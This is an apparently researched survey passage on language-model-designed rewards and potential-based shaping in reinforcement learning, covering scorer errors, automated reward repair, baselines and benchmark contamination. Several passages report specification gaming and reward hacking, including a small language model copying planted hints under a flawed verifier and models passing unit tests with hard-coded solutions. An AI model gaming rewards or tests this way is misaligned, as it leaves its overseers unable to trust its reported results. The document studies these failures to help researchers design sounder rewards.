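Suppose the row of five cells has a dead end to the left of cell 0, and the scorer wrongly gives the dead end a score of 0.9. The agent starts in cell 0 and receives the score of each cell it enters, plus 1 at the goal. The table compares walking straight to the goal, walking to cell 3 and staying there forever, and stepping into the dead end once before walking to the goal.

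| How the score enters the reward | Straight to the goal | Stop in cell 3 | Dead end first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.73 | 0 | 0.59 |
| At every step | 1.97 | 6.34 | 2.58 |
| Only if above 0.8 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Once per cell | 1.97 | 1.24 | 2.49 |
| Divided by the cube of visits | 1.97 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| As a difference | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.49 |

Every remedy removes the incentive to stop in cell 3, but only the difference form makes the direct route better than the detour.

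A threshold removes small, uncertain rewards but leaves confident mistakes. In the row, it also removes all guidance along the correct route, and an agent that stays in the dead end still earns 9 in total. Thresholds help when false positives have low confidence. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot video as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled videos.

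Gumbsch and colleagues make the judge stricter by rewriting its prompt. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests them on clips from 3 to 10 demonstrations, scoring each prompt by the share of failures rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes accepted. A prompt that makes the judge always answer "no" therefore scores 1.00, while one that leads it to accept every success and 2% of failures scores only 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues recognise this danger and repeat the search from several starting points. Their tuned prompts improved learning, but a judge this strict can miss real successes.

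Rewarding an event only once limits how much reward an agent can get from a scoring error, but the agent still keeps that reward. Most of the robot experiments above score a whole attempt once, and the policy still learned to open the wrong drawer. Discounting rewards by visit count doesn't correct the error either, and it can penalise useful repetition. In Crafter, PixL2R scored 10.7 with BiMI's threshold and one-time reward, but 8.0 once the frequency discount was added. The discount also has to shrink the reward fast enough. If the program divided the reward by the square root of the visit count instead of its cube, an agent already in cell 3 could collect about 2.7 by staying there, more than it would get for reaching the goal.

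An ensemble combines several scorers, for example by taking the lowest score, and removes mistakes that only some of them make. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both increased wrong-drawer failures by about 11 points, so combining them would probably not have prevented those failures. Averaging scores from a single model removes fewer mistakes. *Large Reward Models* (2026) averages a video's three highest progress scores to reduce the effect of isolated errors, but the score stays high if the model misjudges an object in every frame.

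In the drawer experiment, the program puts every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, redraws the scene, and scores it again. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. This method needs no labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene, and it cannot detect errors that involve the named object, such as opening the correct drawer only halfway.

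With the difference form, the scorer's errors can still mislead the agent, which can slow learning or prevent it within a limited budget. In VLM-PBRS, this form avoided the poor policies that some agents learned when they received the scores directly, but the agents there also had a correct sparse reward. The drawer policies trained on Robometer had no other signal of success. If their only reward had been a difference of potentials, with a last potential of zero, it would have given them no incentive to open either the wrong drawer or the right one.

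## Whether language-model knowledge reduces or creates specification gaming

Specification gaming is older than language models. Randløv and Alstrøm's hand-written bonus led their bicycle agent to ride in circles. A designer who asks a language model for help therefore wants to know whether the result will have more or fewer loopholes than a hand-written reward.

### The argument that it reduces gaming

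Many loopholes exist because the designer left something out. A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people want and take for granted, so a designer could describe the goal in words and let the model fill in the rest. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) gives this as its motivation. Tasks often have conflicting objectives, and people may find it easier to describe the right balance than to write it as a formula.

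A model might also point out side effects that the designer forgot. *LMPriors* (2022) tested something close to this in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The base reward has no penalty for water. The program asked a language model whether being at each of four distances from the water was good, bad or neutral, and turned the answers into added rewards of −1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. During 100,000 training steps, the agent entered the water 2,917 times with the added reward and 8,278 times without it. Both agents learned the best policy, so the benefit was limited to fewer accidents during training. However, the researchers had already identified the water as a hazard, so the experiment only shows that a model can judge a hazard it is asked about, which is easier than noticing one.

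The third premise is that a model can revise a reward after seeing what the agent did with it. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two versions. In Text2Reward, people watch the trained agent and comment on its behaviour. In a 2024 method by Zeng and colleagues, the language model ranks the agent's attempts and adjusts the reward to fit the ranking. In both, the people or the model must recognise bad behaviour. Eureka relies on a fitness function for this, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* points out that Eureka cannot define good performance on its own.

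### The argument that it creates gaming

A language model usually writes its first reward before any agent has acted, so it has to guess how agents will respond to the bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes an example from DoorKey-8×8, a grid where the agent needs a key to get through a door to the goal. One generated program gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, apparently to encourage movement. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

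For example, suppose the agent steps forward on three steps out of four, γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent that reaches the goal on step 30 earns about 0.75 for the goal and 0.39 in bonuses, or 1.14 in total. An agent that walks in circles can earn up to 1.5, and it earns more than 1.14 once an episode lasts more than about 140 steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that every added shaping component gives the agent something else to exploit.

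Language models may also reward what looks like progress. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, checked 9,954 stored scores that a language model had given to moves in Connect Four. For 79.8% of them, the score matched the rules of the game on whether the move was good, bad or neutral. But 556 of the 3,444 moves that were avoidable tactical errors had a positive score, so an agent trained with these scores would sometimes be rewarded for a mistake. In practice the scores made little difference, perhaps because the program found a stored score for only about a third of the moves it looked up in the first batch of training runs. Agents trained with and without the scores each won 133 of 200 games in the same evaluation.

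The last premise is that everyone who uses the same model inherits its errors. This is true of stored scores, because every agent trained on them learns from the same errors. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests combining rewards from different models to offset the biases of any one model.

For generated programs, the evidence points the other way. On DoorKey-8×8, agents trained on a single program from Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 58.3% of the time on average, and most programs either worked almost perfectly or failed. When the researchers generated three programs and kept the one that did best in a short trial, success rose to 92.3%. If each program had an independent 58.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work 92.7% of the time. The close match suggests that the mistakes on this task varied from one program to the next. On a harder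 task, KeyCorridor, the same calculation gives 67%, and the actual success rate was 60%.

### Diagnosing and repairing generated rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* covers 13 tasks. Nine are MiniGrid grid worlds, two are simulated arms that reach for a target, and two are simulated robots that run or hop. For each task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description and wrote a reward program, and an agent trained on it with PPO. Most settings had ten runs, each with its own program. The researchers found three kinds of failure:

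- Reward flooding. Small bonuses paid at every step, like the 0.02 for moving forward, add up to more than the task reward.
- Misreading the interface. The program treats "turn left" as a direction of travel, for example, or reads a variable that does not exist.
- Weak shaping. The bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary training trouble.

The paper does not claim policy invariance for these programs. It warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes and so encourage the agent to delay finishing. One of its printed programs gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The last bonus appears to stop once the door is open. With γ = 0.99, holding the key indefinitely is then worth about 1, so an agent that has not yet discovered the goal gets more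 reward by leaving the door shut.

The repair loop works as follows:

1. An agent trains for 500 episodes on the current program.
2. If it succeeds in at least 95% of episodes, the loop stops. Otherwise, fixed rules look for a fault. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both numbers are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping is too weak.
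3. The language model receives its program, the results, the warning and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version.
4. After at most three revisions, a fresh agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final program.

In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the success rate in the short trials rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. The first revision removed the bonus for holding the key. The last one added a stagnation penalty after 60 steps without progress. This penalty isn't a difference of potentials either, and it gives the agent a reason to end the episode, even by failing. DoorKey has no way to fail early, but in a grid with lava, a stuck agent could stop the penalties by stepping into it.

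The table shows success rates in percent over the last 100 training episodes. The two running and hopping tasks are missing because they have no success criterion.

| Task | No shaping | One program | With repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
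| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

Repair helped most on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, although a five-run repeat of KeyCorridor reached only 55.2%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping.

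The reward-hacking warnings were sometimes wrong. On the running and hopping tasks, the program recorded every episode as a failure, so the warning appeared in every round and the model kept removing useful parts of its reward. On Hopper, agents trained this way averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same number of episodes. Even on KeyCorridor, switching off the reward-hacking rule raised success from 71% to 100% in a three-run test.

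The controls test whether a model can learn from bad behaviour. When the model was given only its program, the success rate and the average reward, success was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The researchers wrote that list, so much of the improvement came from their own knowledge of how rewards fail.

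In a stricter comparison, the models also received similar advice and a full description of the interface before writing the first program. The researchers tested repair with three models on the two tasks. The effect ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gain, from 84.2% to 99.9% on KeyCorridor, and it went from 91.1% to 99.9% on DoorKey-8×8.

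### Human-written and model-written rewards

Hand-written rewards failed too, giving the worst result in the table on FourRooms. Luan and colleagues also tested a rule-based reward for Connect Four. Agents that received a reward only at the end of the game won 57.2% of games, and adding the rule-based reward lowered this to 46.7%. When the sign of the rule-based reward was reversed, agents won 2.8%, so they were clearly responding to it. Neither study counted how often agents gamed each kind of reward, so their success rates are only indirect evidence about gaming.

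Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) come closer in *DrEureka*. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation to walk forward at 2 metres per second, then measured its speed on a real 5-metre track. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, using Eureka's search. The search tends to favour rewards without safety terms, because a simulated robot can often score higher by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. The researchers therefore added a request for stable and smooth movement to the prompt. Some of the robots also trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical quantities so that the policy copes with the real world.

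| Reward | Domain randomisation | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| GPT-4, no safety request | None | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, with safety request | None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4, with safety request | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| GPT-4, with safety request | GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in the safety request. Without it, the robot did not walk at all; with it, the robot walked nearly as fast as with the human-designed version. With the same randomisation, the human-written and model-written rewards gave about the same speed. GPT-4 could evidently write suitable safety terms, but, as with the water and the list of common mistakes, the search produced a usable reward only after a person raised the issue.

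### What the potential form protects

Under potential-based shaping, a language model's mistakes can't change which policy is best. Hounwanou and colleagues write that this property "does not require trusting the LLM". But as *HarnessMDP* (2026) states the theorem, the best policy is defined by the task's own score, so if that score is wrong, the best policy under shaping is wrong in the same way.

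Suppose water doesn't slow movement in the island task. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the route through the water takes four steps while the dry route takes six. The language model assigns the start a potential of 0.5 and the water a very low one. The table compares shaping with these potentials to a plain penalty of 1 for entering the water on the second step.

| Reward | Through the water | Dry route |
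|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Base reward + potential-based shaping | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Base reward + plain penalty | −0.17 | 0.59 |

However low the water's potential is, shaping subtracts 0.5 from the return of both routes, so the wet route remains better. Only the penalty changes the best policy, because it is not a difference of potentials. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy therefore blocks the language model's corrections as well as its errors. For the model to correct a reward that omits a side effect, the designer has to let it change the base reward and trust its judgment.

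*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a real training run with a flawed base reward. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checking program looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending. During training with GRPO, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Copying the hint received the same reward as answering correctly. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted the same starting potential from both returns, so it could not have favoured the correct answer. The researchers planted this exploit, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites language models that passed unit tests by writing trivial or hard-coded solutions.

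Some flaws in a reward can be found before training. *HERALD* (2026) runs adversarial tests on rewards for agents that search and cite sources, to see whether a reward scores rule-breaking answers higher than ones that follow the rules. These tests and the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) help people fix the reward itself, whereas a potential function neither finds flaws in the reward nor fixes them.

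The protection also disappears if the language model decides whether the task is done. Hounwanou and colleagues include a prompt that makes the model answer DONE or CONTINUE for each subgoal. In their framework the answer only moves the agent on to the next subgoal, and the environment still pays the base reward. Suppose a designer uses the same kind of prompt to pay the base reward as well. A robot has to put a red cup on a shelf, and the model also accepts a red bowl, which is closer. With γ = 0.99 and a starting potential of 0.1, the returns are:

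| Who decides success | Bowl on the shelf at step 10 | Cup on the shelf at step 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| The language model | 0.81 | 0.73 |

If the language model checks success, delivering the bowl is the best policy, and the theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change this. Using the same model for the potential makes the problem worse, because it will probably also score moving the bowl toward the shelf as progress and so lead the robot to the false success sooner. If the simulator checks success instead, the same misleading potential causes some wasted trips with the bowl, but delivering the cup is still the better policy.

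## Baselines, contamination and fair comparison

A speed-up is a difference between two sets of training runs, so it can come from a good potential or a weak baseline. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as how well a study's own agents did.

### What to compare with

Training on the sparse reward alone shows whether the agent needed help, but it is a noisy baseline. Müller and Kudenko report that sparse-reward agents that reached the goal by chance soon found the best policy, while many others earned no reward throughout training. If each agent has a 40% chance of finding the goal, an experiment with five runs has about a one-in-three chance of at most one success, and about the same chance of three or more. The same method could therefore look impressive or ordinary depending on how many baseline runs happened to succeed.

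A hand-written dense reward shows what a person's effort would have achieved, and that effort varies. Meta-World comes with its own dense rewards, but Müller and Kudenko had to write one for the kitchen tasks. Their reward is the sum of the negative distances from the gripper to the handle and from the object to its target.

Other baselines need tuning too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* includes random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a small network cannot yet predict. On DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded in about 14% of episodes when this bonus had a weight of 0.1, and in every episode when the weight was 0.01. Agents with no bonus succeed almost every time. On DoorKey-8×8, agents did not succeed in more than 1% of episodes with any of the three weights tested.

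A potential based on distance takes one line of code, and comparing against it shows whether the language model adds anything. Müller and Kudenko ran a similar control on the door task. They trained the potential on correct rankings computed from distances, but did not use distance itself as the potential.

A baseline that uses the same scores directly as reward separates the effect of the scores from the effect of the potential form. In the PRM4RL experiments, for example, agents that received Φ as reward at every step learned to collect it without finishing the task.

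The last group of controls uses uninformative potentials. These controls are needed because agents in the VLM-PBRS experiments ended up performing better than the sparse-reward agents even when every ranking was wrong. The table shows the effect of these potentials in the row of five cells, with γ = 0.9 and a goal potential of 0 in every case.

| Potential | Cells 0 to 3 | Step 1 → 2 | Step 2 → 3 | Step back 2 → 1 |
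|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scores | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Distance | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.28 |
| Constant | 0.375 in each | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Shuffled scores | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Reversed scores | 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.41 | −0.14 |

The constant potential gives the same small penalty for every step until the agent enters the goal, so it cannot guide the agent there. The step into the goal has a larger penalty, 0.375, but the base reward of 1 outweighs it. A constant potential can still speed up learning by making the agent favour actions it has not tried. The shuffled scores keep the size and spread of the model's scores but not their order. A researcher can use the reversed scores to check whether the agent responds to the order at all.

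Suppose agents need 400,000 steps with the sparse reward, 300,000 with a constant potential and 250,000 with the language model's scores. The study could report a saving of 150,000 steps, but the constant potential saves 100,000 of those without a language model.

### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

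In one study, researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Changing the learning rate instead gave a τ of 0.11.

One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it reached a total true score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 with 0.8.

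The choice of algorithm mattered about as much. On 107 functions written by people, agreement was highest between PPO and A2C, at 0.25. Between PPO and DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, it was −0.04.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the task. The researchers could check 22 of the 30 people for overfitting. Of these, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did clearly better than the one they submitted under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person dropped a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

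More than half of the 30 also submitted a function whose best policy was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. Most had rated how good each situation was and forgotten that rewards add up over time. One function gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

Adding a difference of potentials to the true score cannot cause that last mistake. Potentials can still suit one learner better than another because the shaping formula contains γ and the size of Φ interacts with the agent's initial estimates, as it did on the 25-by-25 grid.

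Most of the studies here used one algorithm with one group of settings. Müller and Kudenko trained everything with SAC and took their settings from RL-VLM-F, the method they were competing with. Ma and colleagues ran the Eureka experiments with PPO settings that the benchmark designers had tuned for the human-written rewards. These settings favour the human-written rewards, but Eureka's search also had hundreds of runs to fit its programs to them. The effect Booth and colleagues found could be weaker in robot tasks, since they tested only one small grid world, but testing a second algorithm would be an easy precaution.

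### Model queries and discarded training runs

Sample efficiency is measured in environment steps, but a study can leave many of them out of its count. For example, in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the repair loop for Hopper, a one-legged robot, runs three trials of 200 episodes each before the final agent trains for 1,000 episodes.

| Agent on Hopper | Trial episodes | Final training | Total | Return |
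|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 453 |
| Repaired program | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 525 |
| Ordinary reward, longer training | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 882 |

The repaired program is 72 points ahead if only the final training counts, but 357 points behind if the 600 trial episodes count as well. Even this comparison is rough, because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls. A better agent takes more steps per episode, so the same number of episodes can contain different numbers of steps.

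Counting the trials changes the results less on the grid worlds. With 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, agents with no shaping still succeeded only 4.7% of the time on DoorKey-8×8, far below the repaired programs. But on KeyCorridor, the longer training raised the success rate of agents trained on a single unrepaired program from 31.2% to 54.8%, which cut the lead of the repaired programs from about 56 points to 32. The paper's chart of how soon agents reach 80% success leaves out the trial episodes, of which there can be up to 1,500 per run.

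The researchers also compared repair with a simple search, allowing each method four calls to the language model and 4,500 episodes. The search wrote two programs, revised them without diagnosis and kept the best. Its agents succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for repair. Neither difference was significant, so there's no evidence that diagnosis helps more than using the same calls and episodes to try alternatives.

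Eureka's five searches per task add up to 400 training runs, but it was compared with existing human-written rewards that got no further tuning. Those rewards also took trial and error, but nobody recorded how much. A fairer baseline would be a human-written reward with the same search budget. Ma and colleagues tried something similar on several two-handed tasks by starting the search from the human reward. The result beat both the original human reward and the ordinary Eureka reward on all of them. Some of Eureka's lead over human-written rewards may therefore come from a difference in tuning.

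Producing training data for a scorer can also take many environment steps. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,300 agents to make the videos for PixL2R. If each had used 500,000 steps, the budget of the later test runs, the videos would have taken 650 million steps. At an assumed saving of 200,000 steps per new task, PixL2R would need 3,250 tasks to save that many. Using human demonstrations instead would avoid the need to train these agents.

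Queries to the model are sometimes cheap. The comparison of three language models in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* took 466 calls and cost an estimated $9.49. VLM-PBRS makes about 5,000 queries per training run, and Müller and Kudenko keep this practical by using models that fit on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor. Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on the task. On a real robot, saving a step is worth many queries, but a fast simulator may run thousands of steps in the time the model takes to compare two images.

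Results can also leave out failed attempts. When the researchers chose the best of three programs, only 5 of 10 runs on the running robot HalfCheetah and 4 of 10 on the hopping robot Hopper finished, because the other programs failed the checks. An average over only the finished runs measures performance as if the method always produced working code.

### Can the model remember the reward?

The reward code for Gym, Isaac Gym and Meta-World is on the public web. A language model trained on Meta-World's reward for opening a drawer may write something close to it when asked for one. The agent will still learn faster, but it becomes doubtful whether the model would help on a task for which nobody has written a reward, which is the case people care about.

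Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned much about Eureka's two benchmarks from the internet, because both appeared around or after September 2021, its knowledge cut-off. The argument is stronger for the two-handed tasks, which came out in 2022, than for Isaac Gym. The Isaac Gym paper dates from August 2021, and some of its tasks are much older. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, was already in Gym.

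*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) provides direct evidence that models have memorized parts of CartPole. It had language models write simulators, which are harder to write than rewards. Some numerical constants in the generated CartPole code matched implementations available online, although the program's logic was different.

Ma and colleagues also found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards, and that the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still worked much better than the human-written ones. The final programs are therefore unlikely to be copies, but the search could have started from a memorized reward and changed it over its five rounds.

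The other is a new task, spinning a pen with a simulated five-fingered hand. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the agent trained first on that and then on a sequence of spinning positions. Agents that skipped either stage could not complete a single turn. This is the best of the three arguments because nobody had published a reward for the task. But the task uses the Shadow Hand environment from Isaac Gym, and turning an object to a target orientation is a common task with that hand. There was also no human-written reward to compare with.

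There seems to be no published rebuttal of these arguments, but they are weaker for newer models. Ma and colleagues promised to release all their prompts, environments and generated rewards, so the training data of a model from 2025 or 2026 may include both the human rewards and Eureka's improvements on them.

A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings shared with the benchmark, for example 50 characters in a row. Outside researchers can't do this for GPT-4 or Claude, since the training data is not public, but they can change the benchmark. *VarBench* (2024) does this for question-and-answer tests. It uses a language model to mark the quantities in each question and write a function that computes the answer, then draws new values and computes a new correct answer each time. A model that memorised the old answers should do worse on the new versions.

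Nobody seems to have published such a test for reward code. Renaming the variables, so that "fingertip_pos" becomes "x3", would probably lower scores even without contamination, because the names carry information that a model can legitimately use. A better test would keep the names and change a convention. For instance, the prompt could state that the door's angle decreases from 60 degrees to 0 as the door opens. A model that reads the prompt would adjust its code, while remembered code would reward closing the door. Even then, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cautions that uneven scores on altered benchmarks don't prove contamination, because a model may have adapted to one format.

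Another test is to compare tasks with and without public solutions. In a small example from the paper on code world models, every model failed every time on 41 programming problems with solutions online, so putting a solution online is not enough for a model to remember it.

Results on MiniGrid similarly suggest that much of the useful information came from the prompt. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* could not determine whether its models had seen MiniGrid code. But with a short prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes mistook the action "turn left" for a move to the left, a mistake that a model that remembered the code well would not make. These errors disappeared when the prompt included a full description of the interface and advice on common mistakes. The success rate with a single program was then 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 58.3% in the earlier runs.

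Contamination also matters less when the methods being compared use the same language model, because both benefit from what it remembers. This applies when Eureka is compared with a method that had GPT-4 fill in reward templates, but not when it is compared with a sparse or human-written reward. Image rankings are probably less affected by contamination, because remembering Meta-World's reward code does not help a model see how far a drawer is open. Ovis2 did no better than chance on Meta-World's drawer and door tasks.

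### How the main studies were designed

The table leaves out results, which the earlier sections give. "Uninformative" means constant, random or reversed potentials.

| Study | Tasks | Runs per setting | Compared with | Missing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues | 16 of 39 scenarios, chosen because dense beat sparse | 15 | Sparse, dense | Distance, direct scores, uninformative | Own network |
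| Eureka, Ma and colleagues | 9 from Isaac Gym, all 20 from Bi-DexHands | 5 | Benchmark's success measure, human-written, templates | Any potential | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Bhambri and colleagues | 3 small grids, 3 larger ones | 5 on the small grids | No shaping, unchecked plan | Random plan that passes the verifier | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| PRM4RL | 10 from Meta-World, 5 from ManiSkill | 5 | Dense, Text2Reward, ELLM, direct scores | Eureka, count-based bonus | GPT-4o |
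| VLM-PBRS, Müller and Kudenko | 4 from Meta-World, 3 from a kitchen | 5 | Sparse, dense, direct scores, wrong rankings on one task | Distance, constant and random potentials | Ovis2 (16B), Qwen3-VL (8B) |
| World Potential Model | ALFWorld, ScienceWorld | 3 | GRPO with outcome reward | Step-by-step credit without scores | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| *When LLM Reward Design Fails* | 13, including some that no method solved | Mostly 10 | Benchmark's reward, hand-written, novelty bonus, search | Any potential | Claude Haiku 4.5, with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks |

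The number of runs means different things in different rows. Ma and colleagues trained five agents on the one program that won the search, so the spread in the agents' results shows how much training varies, not how much Eureka varies from one search to the next. *MLREF* (2026), a later method for writing reward code, runs its whole pipeline three times, keeps the best program and trains agents on it with five random seeds.

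Testing a single generated reward program with several training seeds can hide most of the uncertainty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* crossed five programs with five training seeds on DoorKey-8×8 and trained all 25 combinations. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, and the training seed for none of it. On Hopper, the program accounted for only about 7%. These estimates are rough, but where the program matters as much as it did on DoorKey, five seeds on one program are a poor guide to what the next user will get.

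Goyal and colleagues appear to have selected their scenarios using the same runs that later served as baselines. Some sparse-reward agents will have been unlucky in the chosen scenarios and some dense-reward agents lucky, which makes the sparse baseline look too weak and the dense baseline too strong. The gain over the sparse reward may therefore be a little too high, and the gain over the dense reward a little too low.

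Eureka's scores also need careful reading. On the Isaac Gym tasks, a method's score is its result minus the sparse reward's result, divided by the size of the gap between the human and sparse results. If the sparse reward gives 10, the human reward 11 and Eureka 13, Eureka scores 3, because its gain is three times the human reward's. A task where the human reward barely helps can therefore dominate an average. Each method's result is also the best of ten checkpoints during training, which favors methods whose performance fluctuates most.

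Several of these models are old as of October 2026. The GPT-4 version behind Eureka is more than three years old, and gpt-3.5-turbo was already the weaker model at the time. A stronger model might change the ranking of methods as well as their scores. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, Eureka performed worse but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks, so the search may matter more than the model on those tasks.

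The clearest test with 2026 models compares Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all given the same detailed prompt. On KeyCorridor, the first programs led to success rates of 84.2% for Opus 5, 62.7% for DeepSeek and 52.1% for Haiku. On DoorKey-8×8, DeepSeek's first programs led to 99.5% success, so there was nothing to repair. DeepSeek needed 29 extra attempts during the revisions because its code failed the checks. *MLREF* uses a smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 17 public tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands, so it has the more severe contamination problem of later models.

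In both studies the models wrote ordinary reward programs. Every potential in the table either comes from a language model released in 2025 or earlier or was made without one. Memmel and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to score robot videos, but they used the scores to select and label recorded data, not to shape an exploring agent's reward.
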